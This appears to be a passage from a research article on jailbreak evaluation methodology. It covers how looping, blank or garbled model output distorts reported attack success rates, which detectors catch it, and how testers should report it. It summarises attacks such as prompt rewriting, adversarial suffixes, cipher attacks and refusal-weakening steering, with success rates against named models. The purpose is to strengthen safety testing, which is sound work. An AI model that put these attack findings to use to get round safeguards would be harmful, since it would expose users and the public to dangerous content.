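The findings about capability may conflict because the studies used different attacks. PAIR's rewriting can lose or distort details of the question, and even a very capable target model can't restore a missing number. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged in some versions of the attack, but it may not always have done so. The jailbreaks in the Claude study transform the question by fixed rules, so a sufficiently capable model can recover all of it. Taking the best of ten ways of asking also helps a model that can use extra instructions.

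The two studies also treat degenerate output differently. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions, so in the example with 40 loops, their measure would show a loss of 40% instead of zero. But it would show the same loss for 40 refusals or for 36 extra wrong answers. In half of their ten ways of asking, the model reasons in one message and picks a letter in the next, so a garbled first response could still be followed by a correct guess. The 33.1% and 7.7% are therefore losses of accuracy, and they don't show how much of the output was degenerate.

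### What fifty judged successes can show

Reading the responses directly is more informative, provided the sample includes the right ones. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked models made by merging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one original. They randomly sampled 50 responses from a merged Llama 2 7B model, all of which HarmBench's judge had labelled successes. Two people classified the responses, with strong agreement (a kappa of 0.81). They found 34 coherent answers with specific harmful content, 16 partially coherent ones that were vague or buried in role-play, and no incoherent ones.

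This is good evidence that nonsense accounted for little of the reported success rate. None of the 50 sampled successes was incoherent, so the true share of incoherent text among the judged successes is probably below about 6%. If the share were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would still contain no incoherent text 5% of the time. The fluent but weak answers matter more here, because the attack's average success rate on these models was 65.8% and would fall to about 45% if only the coherent answers counted.

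Zhe and colleagues go further and conclude that every response their judge marks as a success is at least a partial safety failure. A sample of 50 cannot establish that. It also leaves out every response that the judge labelled a failure, and a judge that handles nonsense correctly puts all of it there. In the earlier notation, where d is the degenerate share and q_d the chance that the judge flags such a response,

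share of judged successes that are degenerate = d × q_d / ASR

A value near zero can mean that the model rarely broke down or that the judge rarely flagged the degenerate text as unsafe. With a success rate of 65.8% and an upper limit of 5.8%, d × q_d is at most 3.8%. If the judge flagged 73% of degenerate text, as Llama Guard did in another study, no more than about 5% of all responses could be degenerate. If it flagged 10%, up to 38% could be. Distinguishing these cases would require a second sample, drawn from the responses judged safe.

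The result may not hold for other attacks either. This attack builds its suffixes by editing text in the style of ordinary jailbreak prompts, whereas GCG often produces strings of unrelated tokens.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most measurements of degenerate output in jailbreak tests come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often after researchers had retrained them or used their weights to guide an attack. The Claude results suggest that stronger models handle strange input better, and they probably produce less accidental nonsense too. But those results measure only accuracy, in one family of models. None of the studies described here measured how often attacks make a current frontier model loop or garble its text. Reasoning models can still loop on difficult problems, and the 40% loss on longer tasks is a reason not to extrapolate from short questions.

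More capable models can also give harmful help where weaker ones produced nonsense. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that one attack produced only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but obtained usable answers from some newer models. A success rate that is low because the model was confused may therefore rise in the next generation of models.

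In tests of hosted frontier models, missing replies may be a bigger problem than loops. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Under an attack that searches through many versions of a prompt, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Franco interprets the missing replies as the models declining to answer, although a blank from a hosted service could also come from a filter or a technical fault. Over all attempts, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Over only the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from not replying.

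How the judges handle unusual text also matters more as real successes become rarer. A single persuasive message succeeded against Fable 5 in 33 of 7,826 attempts, or 0.4%. If a less careful judge had also accepted 33 degenerate responses, the reported rate would have doubled.

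## How to detect and report degenerate output

Simple counts can find most blank and looping responses, but they flag some legitimate answers and miss nonsense that doesn't repeat. A tester therefore needs to combine several detectors, check the results by hand for mistakes, and publish how much of the output was degenerate.

### What the detectors measure

A minimum-length check catches blank responses. For repetitive responses, a common measure is the share of distinct words (different words divided by total words), and another is the compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size). Programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a long run of repetition shrinks to almost nothing. Ordinary text shrinks much less. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), gzip reduced human writing to about 54% of its original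 size and machine writing to about 59%.

Counts of single words ignore word order. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead counts sequences of two, three and four tokens. If D_n is the number of different n-token sequences divided by the total number of them, the repetition score is

r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

The score r is 0 when no sequence recurs and approaches 1 when the output loops. The invented reply "Sure, the box the box the box the box the box" has 11 words. If each word is one token, the reply contains 10 two-token sequences, 9 three-token sequences and 8 four-token sequences, but only three different ones of each length, so r = 1 − (3/10)(3/9)(3/8), or about 0.96.

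Lee and colleagues detect repetition by looking for a cycle. Their detector takes a recurring sequence, uses the most common distance between its occurrences as the cycle length, and calculates how much of the response the repeated passage covers. It does this for sequences of many lengths and keeps the highest coverage, so it can find both a repeated phrase and a repeated paragraph.

These measures miss nonsense made of varied words. Perplexity under another model can detect it, because such text is very unpredictable. Loops are very predictable and score low, so a tester needs both an upper and a lower limit. These limits depend on the scoring model and the kind of text. Human writing had an average perplexity of 40 under GPT-2 in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, but about 12 under GPT-2 Large in an older experiment by Holtzman and colleagues.

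The most flexible detector is a language model that judges only the quality of the text, because it can be told to distinguish natural repetition from a loop, which a word counter could not do reliably. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to check a text for machine artefacts and gives it worked examples. The judge should accept a hesitant speaker's "I I I" as natural, but flag a loop in a summary of Cinderella that keeps repeating a sentence about her cruel father.

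Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Matters*, compared language-model judges with a count of repeated four-token sequences. They tested a model built to turn text into vectors for search, which had almost lost the ability to write. Three judges each rated more than 99.9% of its outputs degenerate, and the repetition measure was 99.4%. After retraining, the judges' figures fell to between 2.8% and 3.9%, and the repetition measure fell to 3.3%. All four measures detected the improvement, but their close match is weaker evidence that they would flag the same responses, because the judges' figures count outputs while the repetition measure counts sequences.

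### One set of cut-offs applied

Wolf and colleagues call a response degenerate if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It has fewer than three words.
- Fewer than 20% of its words are distinct.
- It is long and compresses to less than a fifth of its length.

A 60-word response with 9 distinct words has a distinct share of 9/60, or 15%, so it is degenerate under this rule. An ordinary 60-word list with 30 distinct words has a share of 50% and passes. If the list compresses to roughly half its size, as ordinary prose does, it is also far from the compression cut-off. The table adds some cases that are harder to classify.

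| Response | Words | Distinct share | Label under the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of 60 words | 60 | 15% | Degenerate | Degenerate |
| Ordinary list | 60 | 50% | Readable | Readable |
| "Sure, the box the box the box the box the box" | 11 | 27% | Readable | Degenerate |
| "latch ;; verdant 7) unto lid-of }} copper whereas" | 9 | 100% | Readable | Degenerate |
| "I can't." | 2 | 100% | Degenerate | Refusal |
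| Answer encoded as one unbroken string | 1 | 100% | Degenerate | Depends on the decoded text |

The rule suits the failure that Wolf and colleagues describe, such as a single token repeated many times. It would undercount degenerate output in a test where the model mostly writes varied nonsense.

The LoopGuard paper by Xu and colleagues uses a stricter rule, which counts a response as a loop only if it has a low distinct share, compresses well and runs close to the length limit. Requiring all three reduces false alarms but excludes blanks, varied nonsense and loops that end early.

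### How text length shifts the measures

How strict a cut-off is can depend on the length of the response. In ordinary writing, new words become rarer as a text goes on. Suppose a text of n words contains about 3 × n^0.7 distinct words, which is a plausible rate for English prose. Distinct words then make up 88% of a 60-word text, 38% of a 1,000-word text and 19% of a 10,000-word text, so a normal text of 10,000 words would fail the 20% test. Most jailbreak tests collect much shorter responses, but a reasoning model can write 10,000 words before it answers.

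Compression has the opposite problem and can miss repetition in short texts. Suppose a compressor needs 30 bytes to store "the box", the instruction to repeat it and the file header. Five copies, with spaces, take up 40 bytes, so the ratio of compressed to original size is 75% and the loop looks less repetitive than ordinary prose. With 100 copies, the ratio is under 4%. The loop needs at least 19 copies to fall below 20%, so a compression test should apply only to long responses.

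The length limit of the test matters for the same reason. Suppose a model writes 60 words, 40 of them distinct, and then repeats one of its sentences until the limit. At about three words per four tokens, a limit of 128 tokens gives 96 words, of which 42% are distinct. The distinct share falls to 21% at 256 tokens and 10% at 512. Only the 512-token response fails the 20% test, although the model did the same thing each time. Wolf and colleagues collected 256 tokens per response for one attack and 128 for the other two, so their detector had less chance to catch late loops in those two.

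Longer texts also contain longer repeated passages by chance. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that the longest repeat grows with the logarithm of the text's length in random text, and faster in natural language. A tester should therefore use ordinary responses of about the same length and type as those in the test to set cut-offs for repetition.

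### Mistakes that filters make

The filter may discard a successful attack because the answer is encoded, which is a serious error. Some jailbreaks ask the model to reply in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unbroken string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A program that counts words by looking for spaces counts the whole string as one word, and a perplexity detector rates it as highly improbable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) treats decoding or translation as part of the judge's work. The degeneration detector should also receive the decoded text, and if that text is only gibberish, the response is degenerate. Languages that don't put spaces between words, such as Chinese and Thai, need a different way of counting words.

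Lists, tables and code repeat words for good reasons. A data file may use the same field names in every record, and a children's text may use the same sentence pattern throughout. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* includes a model-written example about a food chain, in which the bunny eats the grass and the fox eats the bunny. Exempting structured text from the filter would be a mistake, because Chen and Wang found that loops were especially common in such text. A human reader can check whether each repetition adds anything, such as a new value in the next row of a table.

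Short refusals resemble blank responses in length. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz et al., 2026) counts any response under 20 characters as degenerate, which would include "I can't help." The rule suits that paper's test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong, because the questions called for an explained recommendation and a very short reply was not an adequate answer. In a jailbreak test, a short refusal is often what the developers wanted, and a short answer to a narrow question can be harmful. It is safer to label a response blank automatically only when it has no visible text, and to read the other short ones.

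### Degenerate text that is harmful in itself

Degenerate output does not help with the request, but it can still expose personal data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models, using 36 short openings without a topic, such as "Actually,", and no chat template. They counted an output as containing degenerate text if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

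By this definition, 6.8% of the outputs contained degenerate text, and more than 96% of these ran to the 4,096-token limit. The share ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Some repeated passages contained links to social media accounts or email addresses. Kwon and Zou estimate the rate of such links at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen, apparently as a share of the degenerate samples. Many of the links were invalid or invented, but one Llama output included links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts that worked in January 2026.

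Another output, from a DeepSeek model, repeated a mathematics question and its solution in a format used for chat training data. Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised a training example or invented one in the same format. The working links are better evidence of memorisation, since a model is unlikely to produce matching account names by chance.

These outputs did not come from jailbreak attacks, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often an attack would expose personal data. But the outputs do show that testers should read degenerate text before deleting it. A loop that reveals someone's account is a privacy failure but not a successful answer to a request for weapons instructions, so the test needs a separate label for it.

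### A reporting procedure

The tester should first rule out faults in the test itself. Omitting a marker from the chat template can change a model's behaviour, and omitting the whole template can cause degenerate text. Wolf and colleagues found two such faults in their first evaluation of OLMo-2-7B. The software that collected responses omitted the marker that opens the model's turn, and the attack search omitted a newline. When they corrected the template and repeated the attack, its success rate on the untrained model fell from 56.5% to 40.0%. This 16.5-point drop is larger than most of their corrections for degenerate output.

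Responses that reach the length limit also need checking, because a truncated response is not necessarily degenerate. Sharma and colleagues report truncated and degenerate responses separately. When they strongly altered the internal activity of Phi-3.5 Mini, 87% to 92% of its responses reached the 512-token limit, but fewer than 2% were degenerate. A higher limit would have shown how the truncated responses ended.

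Next, the tester should save every response before any filter removes it, along with the prompt, decoding settings, random seed and reason generation stopped. The record should include the tokens as well as the visible text, since a response made only of special tokens may look blank. It should also distinguish replies from technical errors. Sharma and colleagues' logs contain 11,146 failed calls to their judge models, mostly because of payment or rate limits. After they retried these calls, only two responses lacked a usable verdict. Recording each failure as a negative verdict would have lowered the measured rate for reasons unrelated to the models being tested.

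The tester can then label degeneration, ideally without knowing which attack or defence produced the response. Harm should be labelled separately afterwards, even for degenerate responses, because useful or private information can appear before a response breaks down. In Kwon and Zou's outputs, repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average for DeepSeek and 6,900 for GPT-OSS. They cut each text where the loop began and analysed the part before it. In a jailbreak test, this would preserve a harmful answer that ends in a loop.

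*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two labels should be independent. The researchers weakened refusals in Llama-2-7B by steering, which alters the model's internal activity, and sent it 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 labelled each response safe or unsafe and flagged degenerate text separately. At the strongest setting, 97% of responses were unsafe and 19% were degenerate. These total 116%, so at least 16 of the 19 degenerate responses must also have been labelled unsafe. A human reader would have to judge whether those responses contained anything harmful.

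People should check samples of both labels, including responses that the detector did not flag. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 1,000 responses. A reader finds that 45 of 50 flagged responses are degenerate, and so are 2 of 50 unflagged ones. The estimated degenerate share is

0.10 × 45/50 + 0.90 × 2/50 = 0.126

or 12.6%, compared with the detector's 10%. The estimate is still rough, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% among the unflagged responses. Reading more of these would improve it most.

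The samples must come from every test condition, since a detector's accuracy can vary between them. Wolf and colleagues used a word list to find refusals. In one test it missed 7% to 30.5% of them, depending on how the researchers had trained the model, and it missed the most where the reported refusal rate was lowest. They also read 50 responses on which their automated tools disagreed. Such a sample helps find difficult cases, but it usually overstates the error rate of the whole test.

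Repeating the test with other decoding settings shows whether the share of degenerate output is stable, which it often isn't. When Wolf and colleagues attacked two trained versions of gemma-3-4b with adversarial suffixes, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 lowered the degenerate share from 41% to 21% in one version and raised it from 4% to 12% in the other. A share measured under one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold under the other.

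Evaluators also need to collect several responses per prompt when the model samples its tokens. If a prompt produces degenerate text 5% of the time, ten responses have only a 40% chance of including an example. Repeating a deterministic run adds no information, as Xu and colleagues confirmed when they ran each prompt three times and got identical outputs. But the outputs of hosted models can vary even at temperature 0.

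Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models and scored the responses with the StrongREJECT judge. They use the average of the ten scores to measure a jailbreak's strength and the highest to measure its success. The highest score is much more sensitive to judging errors. If nine responses are refusals that score 0 and the judge wrongly gives a garbled one 0.8, the average is only 0.08, but the highest is 0.8, which is above their cut-off of 0.5. Someone should therefore read the response with the highest score.

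Evaluators also need to test the same model on harmless requests, with and without the defence, to see whether the defence has damaged ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues leave a trained model out of their ranking on harmless prompts if more than 5% of its answers are degenerate. Without this rule, the gemma version that refused least would have ranked best, even though 29% of its answers were degenerate.

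Researchers should publish the detector's cut-offs and the share of degenerate responses alongside the success rates over all responses and over readable ones. The two rates can differ widely. The table illustrates this with figures from König and colleagues, using ranges that cover every possible overlap between the unsafe and degenerate labels.

| Steering of Llama-2-7B | Unsafe, as judged | Degenerate | Unsafe and readable, of all responses | Unsafe, of readable responses |
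|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second strongest | 94% | 1% | 93–94% | 94–95% |
| Strongest | 97% | 19% | 78–81% | 96–100% |

With stronger steering, the share of all responses that were both readable and unsafe fell by at least 12 points, because the model produced unreadable output more often. Among readable responses, compliance stayed about the same or rose. From the first column alone, stronger steering would appear to have produced slightly more harmful help.

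### Healthy and crashed test conditions

Sharma and colleagues offer a precedent for judging when a condition is too damaged to interpret. They steered four open models towards or away from sycophancy at ten strengths and combined each strength with five ways of handling stored memories about the user. They collected answers to 1,550 questions for every combination. They call a condition healthy if at most 20% of the answers are degenerate. They call a steering strength crashed if at least 80% are degenerate under all five ways of handling memories. They publish the results between these limits but base no claims on them.

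Mistral 7B produced usable output at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5, but its output broke down at −6 and 6. Llama 3.1 8B was harder to classify. At a strength of 6, its degenerate share was 17.6% and 19.0% in two conditions and between 20.8% and 25.6% in the other three. The cut-off fell between 19.0% and 20.8%, so a difference of less than two points decided whether a result could support a claim. Fixing the cut-off before grading at least prevents researchers from moving it to save a result they like.

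The researchers describe the 20% limit as "not a demonstrated bias bound", because the remaining responses may be unrepresentative even below it. The success rate over readable responses can also differ considerably from the rate over all responses within the limit. If the rate over readable responses is 50% and degenerate responses count as failures, the rate over all responses is 49% when 2% of responses are degenerate and 40% when 20% are. In the study's main comparison, less than 2% of responses were degenerate and the two rates differed by less than one point. König and colleagues were more cautious than the 20% rule requires. They treated the condition with 19% degenerate output as possibly distorted and relied on the one with 1%.

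A low degenerate share does not guarantee useful answers. When Sharma and colleagues steered different layers of Llama, sycophancy appeared to fall at several of them. The degenerate share at those layers ranged from 5% to 47%, so some passed the 20% rule, but accuracy was only 3% to 15%. The model was giving bad answers instead of correcting the user.

Fixed cut-offs suit jailbreak tests less well. Suppose an attack obtains harmful answers from 30% of requests and degenerate output from another 60%. An attacker could still use the 30%, so discarding the result would hide a serious weakness. Some defences also break the model's output on purpose, so a rule that excludes damaged conditions could remove the responses the test is meant to study. The paired tests used by Sharma and colleagues compare only requests that gave readable responses in both conditions, which has the same drawback for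 a defence such as circuit breakers.

The acceptable share of degenerate answers depends on the size of the effect researchers want to establish. They can compare worst-case ranges, which run from the harmful share alone to the harmful and degenerate shares combined. Suppose an undefended model gives 40% harmful answers and 2% degenerate ones, for a range of 40% to 42%. A defence that leaves 10% harmful and 20% degenerate has a range of 10% to 30%, so it reduces harmful answers even in the worst case, apart from sampling error. A defence that leaves 25% harmful and 20% degenerate has a range of 25% to 45%, which overlaps the undefended model's range, so its apparent benefit could come entirely from degenerate answers. Both defended models would count as healthy at the 20% limit.

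Tests that count a request as a success if any one of many attempts succeeds need a much lower limit on the share of degenerate responses, because the judge's rare mistakes accumulate across attempts. For these tests, and for any comparison with overlapping ranges, a high degenerate share is a reason to read more responses and try other decoding settings before ranking the systems.
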